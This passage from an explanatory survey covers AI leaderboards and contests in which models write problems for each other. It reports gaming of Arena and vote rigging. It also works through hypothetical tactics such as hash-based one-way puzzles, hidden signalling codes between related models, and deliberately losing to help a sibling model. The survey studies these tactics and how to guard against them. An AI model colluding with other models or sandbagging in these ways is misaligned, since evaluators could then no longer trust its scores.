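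The current rules also leave the data advantage in place. Arena shares conversations from private tests with developers to help them improve their models. Its rules require only 20 percent of battles to be between two public models, so up to 80 percent could include an unreleased model.

### The Llama 4 episode

The best-known dispute about the leaderboard was over which version of a model was tested, rather than lucky scores or extra data. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick. According to the encyclopedia article *Arena (AI platform)*, the model ranked above OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the version on the leaderboard was not the one Meta released to the public.

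The ranked version was called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on a technology blog, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the public version to the site and announced a policy change.

Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation of AI, says that when the customized version of Meta's model was asked for the time, it gave a long reply with bullet points, bold text and emojis that never answered the question. Surge accuses Meta of tuning the model specifically to dominate the leaderboard, whereas LMArena said only that Meta's interpretation of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers".

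In this case the score was misleading because it belonged to a different model from the one people could download. The questions were new, and nobody needed to fake a vote. When Arena ranks a model shortly before its public release, the developer must now confirm in writing that the ranked and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ.

### What wins a vote

The customized Maverick also raised the question of what voters reward. Surge AI examined 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52 percent of them. In one example, the winning answer included a made-up quote from Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge sells an alternative to public voting, and some of the disagreements may have been matters of taste, so the 52 percent isn't a reliable error rate. But the example shows a weakness in public voting, because visitors often can't tell whether an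 answer about an unfamiliar subject is true.

*Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), a study of how people use leaderboards, concludes from earlier research that preference votes reward answers that seem helpful but do much less to ensure that the answers are correct, honest or safe. A developer can exploit this by making answers longer, adding headings or having the model praise the user's question.

Arena corrects for some of these effects with *style control*. The idea is to add a term to the rating formula for a visible difference between the two answers, such as length:

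P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^(−(E_A − E_B + *cd*)/400)).

Here *d* is how much longer A's answer is than B's, and *c* is the number of rating points that each unit of extra length is worth. The fit estimates both *c* and the ratings from the votes. Suppose A leads B by 100 points without the correction, but its longer answers account for 40 of them. The corrected lead is 60 points, so when the answers are equally long, A should win about 59 percent of the time instead of 64 percent.

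This correction works only for features that a program can measure. Counting words or headings is easy, but recognizing flattery or unjustified confidence is harder. The correction can also go too far. If longer answers win partly because they contain more useful information, correcting for length takes away some of the credit for that information. The right correction also varies with the task. In August 2025 Arena went back to ordinary Bradley–Terry ratings for models that search the web, after finding that style affected those votes differently.

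Voters can also be biased in ways that no developer intended. In 2026 Arena began turning some conversations with a single model into battles partway through. It found that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had given the earlier answers. Arena added a term to the formula for each bias, which it could do only because it had noticed them.

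### Coordinated votes

Some people may vote dishonestly. Hiding the models' names should make this difficult, but word choice can reveal which model wrote an answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), from researchers at Google and several universities, found that a simple program could recognize a chosen model's answers with more than 95 percent accuracy. Someone could use such a program to vote for that model whenever it appeared.

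In the researchers' simulations, moving a leading model up or down by one to four places took between a few hundred and a few thousand dishonest votes. Casting those votes could require tens or hundreds of thousands of visits to the voting page, because each model appears in only a small share of battles. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed that an attacker could avoid most of this work by voting in every battle, including those without the target model. These votes can also affect the target's rank because the formula fits all the ratings together. Their simulated attacker could improve a model's rank by adding only hundreds of votes to a record of about 1.7 million.

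Neither team attacked the live site, and the operators said at the time that they knew of no real attempts. The site already had protection against automated voting, limits on voting speed and checks for malicious users. With the Google-led team, the operators planned to add login requirements and more tests to keep out bots. The team found that the defences together made an attack substantially more expensive. Min and colleagues also tried several defences and concluded that the site needed stronger ones.

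Arena has since tightened its filters. It discards conversations in which a visitor tries to find out a model's name, which make up less than 4 percent of votes. It also limits how often the same prompt can count, which removes about 10 percent, and excludes people whose voting patterns are statistically abnormal. A careful attacker could ask ordinary questions and vote honestly most of the time, so these filters probably catch crude attacks more easily than subtle ones.

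Outsiders can do little to check for such attacks. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that the public data don't identify the voters, so one person might have cast a thousand votes.

### Known voters and other measures

One alternative is to record who votes. HUMAINE, a rival leaderboard, has 174,000 votes on 33 models, along with each voter's age, country, ethnicity and political affiliation. Organisers can then check whether one group dominates the result and give the others more weight. Knowing who voted should also make it harder for one person to pose as many voters.

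*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) used these votes to study disagreements between groups, and found substantial disagreement on LMArena as well. A single ranking hides such differences. The paper instead proposes a *maximal lottery*, which can divide first place among several models when no model beats every other by a majority.

But dividing the votes by group leaves few for each comparison. The study's HUMAINE sample had 15 models, which form 105 pairs, and 2,998 votes from Republicans, or about 29 per pair. With so few votes, the margin of error on a win rate is about 18 percentage points, so two groups can easily seem to disagree by chance. Known voters can also be as impressed by a confident wrong answer as anonymous voters.

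Arenas for a single profession can separate models more clearly. *DSArena* (2026) asked people to compare reports by AI agents for data science. Claude Opus 5 won 324 of its 366 comparisons and led the next model by 133 points, enough to win about 68 percent of battles between them. But the ranking is based on 2,038 votes, so a dishonest group would need far fewer votes to change it than in a larger arena. Reversing 37 of Claude Opus 5's wins would lower its win rate by 10 percentage points.

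Arena no longer relies on votes alone. In June 2026 it launched a leaderboard for AI agents that also uses signs of success or failure, such as whether users download the finished file or have to repeat a request. One of the scores, for "steerability", originally gave a model credit for fixing a mistake as soon as the user pointed it out, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and one that was right from the start earned none. Until Arena corrected this in September 2026, a developer could have raised the score with a model that made mistakes and then fixed them, whatever users asked. New questions keep developers from preparing the answers, but developers can still exploit weak rules for entry, sampling or judging.

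## How do AI models test each other with problems they write?

In 1535 two Italian mathematicians, Antonio Maria Fior and Niccolò Tartaglia, set each other problems in a public contest. Fior's teacher had taught him how to solve one type of cubic equation, such as x³ + 6x = 20, and Fior boasted that nobody else could do it. But Tartaglia had worked out the method independently. He quickly solved Fior's problems, while Fior couldn't solve any of Tartaglia's.

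Spectators could see who had won without knowing the method. Finding the answer to x³ + 6x = 20 was hard in 1535, but anyone could put 2 in place of x and check that the total is 20. The contest also had no fixed level of difficulty, since each man could set the hardest problems he knew how to solve.

Several recent systems copy this arrangement, using language models as both proposers and solvers. They differ mainly in where the correct answer comes from and what happens when a proposer gets its own problem wrong. ZeroSumEval, a related project, is limited to seven types of game that people designed.

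### Predicting what a program prints

In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025) had models write short Python programs and predict what each other's programs would print. One program numbers the letters of "hello" from 0 and adds up the positions of the letters whose numerical code is above 108. Only the "o" in position 4 qualifies, so the program prints 4.

A game of SKATE has 50 rounds. In each round, every model writes one program and nine wrong answers. The system runs the program to find the right answer, so a model can't put a mistake in the answer key. The question is valid if the program runs without an error and the nine wrong answers are all different. A model has three attempts per round, and if they all fail, it contributes no question.

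A question must also differ from the ones the same model has already asked. The system converts each program into a list of numbers, with similar programs getting similar lists, and rejects a question if its list is too close to an earlier one. This stops a model from repeating one good trick 50 times. Gould and colleagues set the cut-off by looking at 2,977 questions, and they warn that the rule removes near-copies but doesn't guarantee variety. All the models could still share a weakness that none of their questions test.

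Every model then answers every question, including its own, by choosing from four options. In a trial with ten questions, Claude Sonnet 3.5's accuracy changed with the choice of wrong answers and with their order. The system therefore repeats each question many times, each time picking three of the nine wrong answers at random and shuffling the options. It stops when the standard error of the model's accuracy falls below 0.05.

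A model that is right half the time needs about 100 attempts to reach that point, and one that is right 90 percent of the time needs about 36. The rule works less well for very high scores, because if a model gets its entire first batch right, the calculated standard error is zero and the system stops testing it. With a first batch of ten, a model with a true accuracy of 90 percent has a 35 percent chance of a perfect score.

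To rank the models, the system compares the accuracies of each pair on each question. The more accurate model wins, unless the difference is less than 0.05, which counts as a draw. When two equally good models are each right about half the time, luck alone will produce a winner in nearly half of these comparisons. Either model is equally likely to get these wins, so they tend to cancel out over a whole game.

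The results go into TrueSkill, a rating method that keeps an estimate of each player's skill and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. Each model starts with a skill of 25 and an uncertainty of about 8.3. A surprising result changes the estimate a lot while the uncertainty is large, but each new result matters less as results accumulate and the uncertainty shrinks. Online Elo, by contrast, adjusts ratings using a fixed step size.

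Defeating the other models earns a proposer nothing by itself. It benefits only if it answers its own question correctly when they don't.

### Can weaker models test stronger ones?

Six models from 2024 and 2025 played the main game. Claude Sonnet 4 finished well ahead, with a skill of 30.7. Sonnet 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o came next, with skills between 24.1 and 25.7, and two versions of Claude Haiku came last with 21.8 and 21.7.

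Gould and colleagues also tested whether questions written by weaker models could be used to rank stronger ones. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the two Haikus first played a game. The two Sonnets then answered the questions from that game without writing any. Those questions distinguished the Sonnets from each other, and the ranking stayed nearly the same when the Sonnets joined the game and added their own questions.

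This can work because a model doesn't need to be able to answer the SKATE questions it writes. A weak model can write a program too complicated for it to follow, and running the program will still produce the answer. Haiku 3.5, for example, wrote no valid questions that it could answer more than 55 percent of the time.

The method could be useful for testing models that are more capable than any available examiner. But so far the only evidence is one comparison between two models from the same company that were already far apart in the ratings. The questions would also stop working once the stronger models could answer all of them.

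SKATE's ranking of the models agreed closely with their rankings on two established tests, MMLU-Pro (rank correlation 0.92) and GPQA Diamond (0.90), but less closely with their ranking on Humanity's Last Exam (0.58). These figures are rough because each comparison included only five or six models. Among five models, swapping two neighbours lowers a perfect correlation to 0.9.

A more basic limit is that SKATE's current questions ask a model to predict what a program will print, and a model that can run code can just run the program. Gould and colleagues accept that these questions suit only models that can't run code, and suggest other tasks that a computer can check, such as proofs in a formal language.

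### Do models write questions that suit themselves?

A model can gain an advantage by writing questions about things it is good at. To look for this, Gould and colleagues kept a question only if the model that wrote it answered it correctly more than 55 percent of the time, as if the model had checked that it could answer before asking. Among the remaining questions, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Haiku 3 and Sonnet 4 each did best, relative to their rivals, on their own. Sonnet 3.5 came close to doing so, and none of Haiku 3.5's questions met the threshold.

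The filter alone would produce some of this effect. Suppose two models each answer 60 percent of all questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the first model keeps only the questions it gets right, it scores 100 percent on them and the second scores 60 percent, even though neither model is better and neither picked subjects it was better at. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the models can identify their own strengths.

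The cause matters less for the fairness of the contest. If models earn credit for answering their own questions, and check beforehand that they can, each has an advantage on the questions it wrote. The models that write the most valid questions then benefit most. In SKATE, some models wrote many more valid questions than others over the 50 rounds, though the actual ranking didn't filter out questions that the models writing them couldn't answer.

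### Puzzles whose author must supply an answer

In *The Token Games*, Henniger and Poesia (2026) designed duels in which models score only on each other's puzzles and a proposer has to show that it knows an answer. Each puzzle is a Python function that returns true or false, and any input that makes it return true is a solution. Like the cubic equation in Tartaglia's contest, the function can be used to check an answer without revealing how to find one.

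The proposer submits the function and its own solution, and the system runs the function on that solution. If the function returns false or crashes, the solver scores a point and the round ends. If the solution works, the solver receives the function but not the proposer's notes. The proposer scores if the solver fails, and the round is a draw if the solver finds any working answer. A duel has 14 rounds, and the models swap roles after each one. Both models can see the earlier puzzles and their results, so a proposer can adjust the difficulty.

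The following rounds show the three possible results:

- **A draw.** Claude Opus 4.8 asked for a very large number that is both a square and a sum of consecutive whole numbers starting from 1. A small example is 36, which is 6 × 6 and also 1 + 2 + … + 8. GPT-5.4 found one with 19 digits.
- **A point for the proposer.** Gemini 3.1 Pro asked for a text made up only of letters that produces itself when Python evaluates it. The answer is "x", because the function stores the solver's text under that name. GPT-4o didn't see this.
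- **A point for the solver.** Gemini 3.1 Pro asked for whole numbers *u* and *v* that satisfy *u*² − 61*v*² = 1, with *v* above 10^17. Fermat set a version of this problem in 1657. Gemini knew the theory but made a mistake in the multiplication, so GPT-5.5 scored without having to answer.

A point doesn't always reflect a difference in reasoning. In one round, Claude Opus 4.8 found the intended answer but put formatting marks around it, so the program rejected it. In another, GPT-5.5 built a new puzzle from the first block of Bitcoin transactions. A solver working by trial and error might have needed more than four billion attempts, but Claude Opus 4.7 gave the number from memory. Henniger and Poesia point out that well-known facts are therefore a poor choice for a proposer, since a rival has probably memorized them too.

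### How often do models misjudge their own problems?

Henniger and Poesia tested 18 models, some of them the same model at different settings. Each pair played six duels, with each model going first in three. The 918 duels produced 12,852 puzzles. Opponents solved 55.6 percent of them and failed to solve another 16.3 percent that were valid. In the remaining 28.2 percent, the proposer's own solution was wrong.

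Every model was much better at solving puzzles than at writing valid ones that defeated an opponent, as these six examples show.

| Model | Solved opponents' valid puzzles | Got its own puzzle wrong | Defeated the opponent as proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.6% | 9.7% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.5, low effort | 89.3% | 66.4% | 9.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.5% | 2.4% | 13.3% |
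| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.9% | 51.8% | 11.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.5% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

Proposers failed in two opposite ways. Gemini 3 Flash wrote puzzles that were too hard for it, and got more than half of them wrong. Sonnet 4.6 rarely made a mistake, but its puzzles were too easy, and its opponents solved 602 of the 714.

GPT-5.5's results at two effort settings suggest that many of the wrong solutions come from a lack of checking. At low effort, the model produced about an eighth as much text over the tournament as it did at the higher setting. It still solved most of its opponents' puzzles but got two-thirds of its own wrong. The errors also depend on the rules of the contest, since many were arithmetic slips or misunderstandings of how Python behaves that a proposer could have caught by running its puzzle before submitting it.

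A model can write a valid puzzle that it can't solve from scratch, because it can start with the answer and build the puzzle around it. Henniger and Poesia gave each model its own valid puzzles again, this time without its notes. Overall, the models solved 90 percent of them. GPT-5.4 solved only 82.8 percent of its own, although it had solved nearly all of its opponents' puzzles.

This second attempt also offers some evidence about whether models favour themselves. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 77.4 percent of its own valid puzzles, while its opponents had solved 85 percent of them. Writing a puzzle therefore didn't guarantee an advantage in solving it, but the comparison doesn't rule out a small one because many of those opponents were stronger. After adjusting for the strength of both models, the researchers also found that solvers did no better on puzzles from models made by their own developer.

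Proposers made their puzzles harder as a duel went on. Opponents solved 594 of the 918 puzzles from the first round and 490 of those from the last. But nearly half of that drop came from puzzles that the proposer itself got wrong, which rose from 207 to 254. Valid puzzles that the opponent failed to solve rose from 117 to 174.

### What does a duel rating measure?

Henniger and Poesia converted the duel results into Bradley–Terry ratings on the Elo scale. GPT-5.4 ranked first with a rating of 1,746, and GPT-5.5 ranked second with 1,445. With that gap, GPT-5.4 should score about 85 percent in duels between the two, counting a draw as half a win. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the results, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 ranked first and second in 97 percent of the samples. The ranking was also stable across the three repetitions of the tournament, with a correlation of about 0.95 between them.

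A stable rating can still be a poor guide to how well a model solves problems. GPT-5.4 was rated far above GPT-5.5, mainly because of its success as a proposer. The two were almost equally good at solving puzzles, and GPT-5.5 did better on four of the five established benchmarks in the study.

Writing puzzles counts for so much because solving a valid puzzle earns only a draw. Points come from defeating an opponent or from an opponent's failure to solve its own puzzle. At low effort, GPT-5.5 gave away an average of 4.6 points per duel through invalid puzzles. It finished with a rating of 739, far below Claude Haiku 4.5's 1,000, although it was much better at solving. Solving rates are therefore a better measure of problem-solving ability than the duel rating.

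The proposers seem to have succeeded by writing puzzles that are hard in general, rather than traps for one opponent. The researchers gave all the valid puzzles to three models outside the duels, which solved 23 percent of GPT-5.4's puzzles and 96 percent of Haiku 4.5's. The proposers whose puzzles were hardest for these three models were almost exactly those that had defeated the most opponents. This answers part of the objection to Adversarial NLI, where the questions were hardest for the model that the writers had tried to beat.

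The duel ratings also agree fairly well with benchmarks written by people. The rank correlation was 0.84 with ARC-AGI, 0.77 with both GPQA Diamond and a test based on text adventures, 0.72 with SWE-Bench Pro and 0.69 with Humanity's Last Exam. The correlation with Humanity's Last Exam rises to 0.78 without GLM-5.2, which came fourth of 14 models on the exam but twelfth of 18 in the duels, partly because it got a third of its own puzzles wrong.

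These figures are less certain than the paper suggests. Henniger and Poesia calculated 15 correlations, using separate ratings for duels, proposing and solving. When researchers test many relationships at once, some will look significant by chance, so they apply a stricter standard. Henniger and Poesia report that all 15 correlations meet it, but five don't in their detailed results: two with Humanity's Last Exam and all three with SWE-Bench Pro. The correlation of 0.69 is compatible with a true value between 0.26 and 0.91.

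Agreement with older tests has limited value. It shows that the duels measure something related to what those tests measure. The duels cost about $2,350 and needed no human question writers, while Humanity's Last Exam had a $500,000 prize fund for its questions. But if leaks or practice have distorted the older rankings, a better test should disagree with them in places, and a correlation can't show which ranking is right.

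### Mathematics problems checked by another model

SKATE and The Token Games both check answers by running a program, but many good problems have no program that can check them. MathDuels, a 2026 mathematics contest, uses a language model as the checker instead.

Each of the 19 participating models writes 30 math problems, five in each of six areas, from algebra to probability. The system first prepares instructions for a particular area, the model then writes a problem, and a final step makes the problem harder. The other models try to solve it.

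A verifier, GPT-5.4, then reviews the problem and the answers. It excludes the problem if the problem is badly posed. Otherwise it judges which answer is correct, and it can overrule the model that wrote the problem. One problem by Kimi K2.5 amounts to counting the ways to choose hours on a clock face, including choosing none, so that no two are within two hours of each other. Kimi's answer was 199, but the correct answer is 98, which 16 of the 19 models found. MathDuels kept the problem in the contest with the corrected answer, whereas in The Token Games the mistake would have ended the round.

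Each model receives one rating as a solver and another as an author, and its overall rating is the average of the two. A statistical method called the Rasch model estimates each solver's ability and each problem's difficulty, and authors get credit for difficult problems.

The participants wrote 570 problems, of which 559 were valid. That is a far higher share than in The Token Games, largely because an author's wrong answer doesn't make a problem invalid here. But 39 percent of the valid problems didn't separate the models, because every solver answered them correctly.

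Many of the easy problems were standard exercises. All 19 models solved a problem by MiniMax-M2.7 that required them to decide whether a simple function is continuous at zero and answer 1 for yes or 0 for no. Only 8 solved a problem by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best author, that required them to count the different mathematical groups of order 2,024 that satisfy an unusual condition. Average accuracy was lowest in discrete mathematics, at 82.5 percent, and highest in probability and statistics, at 92.2 percent. The designers suggest that hard counting problems are easier to write correctly than hard problems in more technical fields, so the difference may reflect the models' ability to write problems more than the difficulty of the subjects.

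A model's ratings as a solver and as an author can differ widely. Grok 4.20 came seventh as a solver but last as an author. Gemini 3 Flash, at its low-effort setting, was the worst solver but the eighth-best author. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first overall with 1,919 points, just ahead of GPT-5.4 with 1,870, although GPT-5.4 had the higher solver rating. Their margins of error overlap, and models in the middle of the table could plausibly move up or down by several places.

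GPT-5.4 thus judges the problems and is also one of the leading competitors. To check its decisions, the designers had Gemini 3.1 Pro judge 414 of the problems as well. The two models agreed on whether to exclude a problem 97.5 percent of the time. Among the problems both kept, they chose the same answer 99.4 percent of the time, disagreeing on only two. Each model was wrong about one of those two, but both corrected their mistakes when each tried the problems two more times and the designers took its most common answer.

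The agreement on answers is good evidence that GPT-5.4 wasn't simply favouring itself. The agreement on exclusions is weaker evidence, because only 11 of the 570 problems were invalid, and a verifier that accepted every problem would have matched GPT-5.4's decisions about 98 percent of the time. The second verifier was also a leading contestant, so the check could miss mistakes that both models make.

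### Can such a contest run out of hard problems?

Henniger and Poesia argue that duels can't become saturated, because a stronger model can always beat the current leaders. MathDuels similarly claims that its problems will become harder as its participants improve. This is partly right, because a contest has no maximum score, unlike a fixed test. But ratings can only separate models that sometimes beat each other. If two models solved every valid puzzle the other wrote and never got their own wrong, every round would be a draw. Their ratings would be equal even if one could solve far harder problems that neither knew how to write.

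The best models are already close to that point as solvers. GPT-5.4 failed only 5 of the 455 valid puzzles it received, and GPT-5.5 failed 12 of 494. The Token Games can still tell them apart because they differ as proposers, but good proposers are rare. Fewer than one puzzle in six was both valid and too hard for the opponent, and 4 of the 18 models wrote more than half of those puzzles. If proposers could run their code before submitting a puzzle, most of the invalid puzzles would probably disappear, along with the points proposers give away by submitting them.

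MathDuels offers some evidence that newer models will keep the contest difficult. When two new models joined, the earlier leaders failed 27.6 percent of the newcomers' problems, compared with 8.0 percent of the problems from earlier participants. Two models are too few to establish a trend, however, and a newer model isn't always better at writing problems. In The Token Games, GPT-5.5 defeated its opponents much less often than the older GPT-5.4 did. The contest will stay useful only if models improve at writing problems at least as fast as they improve at solving them.

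Contests are also limited by how they check answers. A program can check solutions to extremely hard puzzles, and some unsolved questions in mathematics would fit the format of The Token Games. But the proposer has to supply a solution, so it can use one of these questions only if it has solved it. The proposer can also make a puzzle as hard as it likes by hiding a key in it, which keeps the models' ratings from converging without requiring more ability.

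MathDuels needs a verifier that can recognize the right answer. If a new model writes a problem that only it can solve, and several rivals agree on the same wrong answer, the result looks much like Kimi's clock problem, where Kimi was wrong and nearly every other model was right. The verifier has to work out the mathematics itself to tell the two cases apart, so it is most likely to make mistakes on the problems that would best distinguish a new leader.

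## How can a question writer win without being more capable?

In the duels between models, a proposer scores when its opponent fails. There are easier ways to make an opponent fail than writing a harder problem, though the organisers hope otherwise. A proposer could ask "What number am I thinking of?", and even a far more capable opponent would have to guess.

Organisers have three main defences. They can make the proposer supply a solution, have a program check the answers, or ask a judge, usually another model, to review the question. No single defence stops all five tactics in the table.

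| Tactic | Proposer must supply a solution | A program checks the answers | A judge reviews the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | Fails | Works unless the proposer disguises the secret | Works if the judge spots it |
| One-way puzzle | Fails | Fails | Fails unless the rules ban such puzzles |
| False answer key | Fails | Works | Works if the judge can solve the problem |
| Ambiguous wording | Fails | Mostly works | Works if the judge notices |
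| Signals between related models | Fails | Fails | Mostly fails |

### Secrets and one-way puzzles

Requiring question writers to supply a solution doesn't stop them from asking about private information, because they know the answer. A judge such as the MathDuels verifier should reject a question that openly asks the solver to guess a number.

A proposer can also win by disguising the answer in the checking program, which must contain whatever it needs to recognize that answer. If the secret number is 7,391, the simplest program compares each guess with 7,391, so anyone who reads the code can see the answer. But the proposer can disguise the number with a *hash function*, a quick calculation that turns any text or number into a fixed-length code. For a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to reverse the calculation. The program stores only the code and applies the same function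 to each guess, so it can recognize the number without revealing it. If the number has 30 digits, trying every possibility at a billion a second would take about 30 trillion years.

This is a *one-way puzzle*, which is easy to make and check but extremely hard to solve without the secret. Another example is to multiply two very large prime numbers and ask for the factors. The proposer can supply the factors, and a program can confirm them by multiplying. A judge would find the problem clear, with one right answer. The rating formula in *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) would even give the proposer the most credit, because it rates a problem that no solver answers correctly as the hardest.

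The factors aren't strictly private information, because a solver with enough computing power could find them. But the proposer never had to, so its win doesn't show that it is better at factoring.

The Token Games requires proposers to supply a solution, which a program checks, but Henniger and Poesia found that the strongest proposers still favoured cryptography and hashing puzzles. Cryptography appeared in 51 percent of GPT-5.5's puzzles and hashing in 48 percent of GPT-5.4's. Three models that weren't in the duels solved 45 percent of the cryptography puzzles, compared with 72 percent of all valid puzzles.

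Many of these puzzles were not true one-way puzzles. DeepSeek-V3.2 based one on RSA, an encryption method that relies on large numbers being hard to factor, but the number to factor was only 1,022,117, or 1,009 × 1,013. GPT-5.5 hid a 24-letter password that nobody could have found by trial and error, but the password was "passwordPASSWORDpassword", which comes from a published set of test values, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognized it.

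The proposers couldn't run code, so they had to do any encryption in their written reasoning or use published values that a rival might remember. With code, a proposer could make a perfect one-way puzzle in a few lines. Letting proposers run code to test their puzzles would prevent many honest mistakes, but it would also make this tactic much easier.

So far there is little sign that models would exploit one-way puzzles. Xu and colleagues let four of the strongest question writers in MathDuels run code while writing problems, and solvers that could also run code failed about as often as before (21.8 percent, compared with 21.1 percent). The instructions did not rule out one-way puzzles, and heavy use of them should have raised the failure rate.

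Henniger and Poesia retested proposers on their own puzzles without their notes. Their counts imply that GPT-5.4 solved 332 of the 431 puzzles that had defeated its opponents, or 77 percent, so most of its wins probably didn't depend on a hidden secret. This isn't conclusive, because a model might pick the same "random" password twice. GPT-5.4 failed to solve the other 99. Henniger and Poesia interpret such puzzles as really difficult, but a good one-way puzzle would produce the same result.

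Gould and colleagues in effect made this test part of SKATE's rules by requiring proposers to answer their own questions. A program that can't be followed without a secret would therefore earn its author nothing.

### False keys and unclear wording

A proposer can also ask an easy question and claim that the right answer is wrong. Requiring the proposer to supply a solution doesn't prevent this, because it can supply a false one. SKATE and The Token Games prevent it by running a program to check whether an answer is right.

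A judge can catch a wrong answer key only by finding the right answer. When the MathDuels verifier corrects a key, the credit for that problem can't exceed the average difficulty of the author's correctly answered problems. So a wrong key that the verifier catches can't raise the author's rating, but it doesn't necessarily lower it.

Judges make mistakes too. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) studied a defence in which an AI judge commits to its own answer before grading someone else's. A large, expensive judge and a smaller, cheaper one attempted each task three times. On a task about time intervals, the large judge succeeded once and the small one all three times. The large judge had also praised answers containing the same kind of mistake it made, while the small one had not. The defence backfired on a task about durations, which neither judge could solve.

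The test cost 3 pence for the small judge and 15 pence for the large one, so organisers could easily run it before choosing a judge. But it needs tasks with reliable answers that the judge hasn't seen. When participants write new problems, nobody has reliable answers in advance, and a judge that did well on older problems may still fail on the hardest new ones.

A proposer can win with ambiguous wording much as it can with a secret, because only the proposer knows which meaning it intended. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) warns against making the instructions for a medium-difficulty task vague so that models fail. Some tasks go from very hard to very easy once someone fixes a mistake in them, which suggests that the mistake was the main difficulty.

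Writing the question as a program removes most of this ambiguity, since code has an exact meaning. That meaning may differ from what the proposer intended, which can help the solver. One of DeepSeek-V3.2's puzzles in The Token Games required a number that a particular encryption step leaves unchanged. The intended answer was 233,341,700,023, but GPT-5.5 answered 1, which also works. A judge can reject unclear questions written in ordinary language, but may miss a second meaning if it reads the question as the proposer did.

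### Signals between related models

Two models from the same developer could share a code. Suppose both know that the answer to a question is "yes" if the question has an even number of words, and "no" otherwise. One can then ask about a coin flip that only it has seen, and the other will always be right. A program would confirm that the solution is correct, and a judge who doesn't know the code would see only a strange question. If the pair used the code in a sensible question, the judge would see nothing wrong.

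In SKATE's multiple-choice format, the proposer can also hide a clue in the wrong answers, because it writes them. For example, it could make all nine end in 7. Any model that knew the pattern, including the proposer when it answers its own question, could then often pick out the right answer without reading the program. Rivals might notice such a simple pattern, but a developer could train its models to use a subtler one.

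Related models can also help each other by losing on purpose. In The Token Games, a model could submit invalid puzzles to a related model and fail to solve the ones it receives. Each model played 102 duels, 6 against each opponent, so one colluding model could fix about 6 percent of another model's results, and ten could fix more than half.

*Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) studies open contests in which anyone can enter under as many names as they like. A participant collects the winnings of every name they control, but the public record doesn't show which names those are. This makes a rule against helping one's own models hard to enforce. The danger is smaller when organisers choose well-known commercial models themselves, since they know which company made each one.

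Nobody has shown that related models signalled to each other in any of these contests. In The Token Games, solvers did no better on questions written by models from their own developer. That is evidence against frequent signalling, but the test could miss a code that a pair used only occasionally.

### How SepaRank works without a judge

In July 2026, Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues at Princeton proposed SepaRank, a contest that needs neither a program nor a judge to decide which answers are right. Their paper, *Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale*, argues that examiners may eventually be unable to tell which problems are both hard and possible to check. SepaRank therefore rewards proposers for questions that divide a group of solvers, rather than ones that defeat a single opponent.

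A round works as follows:

1. The proposer writes a question with two possible answers, labelled 1 and 0, and secretly commits to one of them, *b*.
2. Each solver *i* sees the question and reports *p_i*, the probability that the proposer committed to 1.
3. The contest reveals *b*, and each solver loses (*p_i* − *b*)². This is the *Brier loss*, which runs from 0 for a confident correct report to 1 for a confident wrong one.
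4. The proposer earns the variance of the reports, meaning the average squared distance between each report and their mean.

The solvers predict the answer the proposer committed to, which may not be the true answer. This means no judge has to decide what is true.

The Brier loss encourages solvers to report what they believe. If the chance that *b* is 1 is *q*, a solver who reports *p* can expect to lose

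*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The solver can't change the last term, and the squared term is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Solvers are *calibrated* if the probabilities they state match how often the outcomes occur, and calibrated solvers lose less in the long run.

Suppose the proposer flips a coin in private and asks whether it landed heads. Every calibrated solver reports 0.5, so the variance is 0 and the proposer earns nothing. A one-way puzzle fails for the same reason. If the proposer multiplies two huge primes and asks whether the smaller one ends in 3, the solvers can't factor the product, but they know that large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 about equally often, so they all report 0.25 and the variance is again 0. An honest question such as "Does France share a land border with Brazil?" can earn the proposer more, because some solvers will remember French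 Guiana and others won't.

The protection depends on solvers not being overconfident. If one solver reports 1 on the coin flip and the other four report 0.5, the proposer earns 0.04. GPT-4o mini was overconfident in Han and colleagues' experiment. It was on the wrong side 40 percent of the time, and its average loss was 0.388, more than the 0.25 it would have lost by answering 0.5 to everything.

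Accomplices can break the protection completely. If two of the five solvers know the proposer's code and the coin landed heads, the reports are 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The proposer earns 0.06, its accomplices lose nothing, and each honest solver loses 0.25. All three conspirators therefore come out ahead of the honest solvers on a question that doesn't measure capability. Han and colleagues say only that their design reduces the incentive to use private information, not that it removes it.

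### Why a false answer can pay

Suppose a proposer asks whether 2 + 2 equals 4. If all the solvers trust the answer key, they report 1 and the proposer earns nothing. But if some suspect that the proposer has committed to the false answer, the five reports might be 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Their mean is 0.6, and the variance is

(0.16 + 0.16 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.36)/5 = 0.14.

The highest possible variance with five solvers is 0.24, when three are certain of one answer and two of the other. A trivial question can therefore earn more than half the maximum when all five solvers know the arithmetic and disagree only about whether the proposer is lying.

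Lying doesn't change the proposer's reward in the current round, because the solvers report before they see *b*. It helps the proposer in later rounds. Solvers can look back at earlier rounds, so if the proposer has sometimes lied, they will doubt the answer to its next easy question.

### What happened in the experiment

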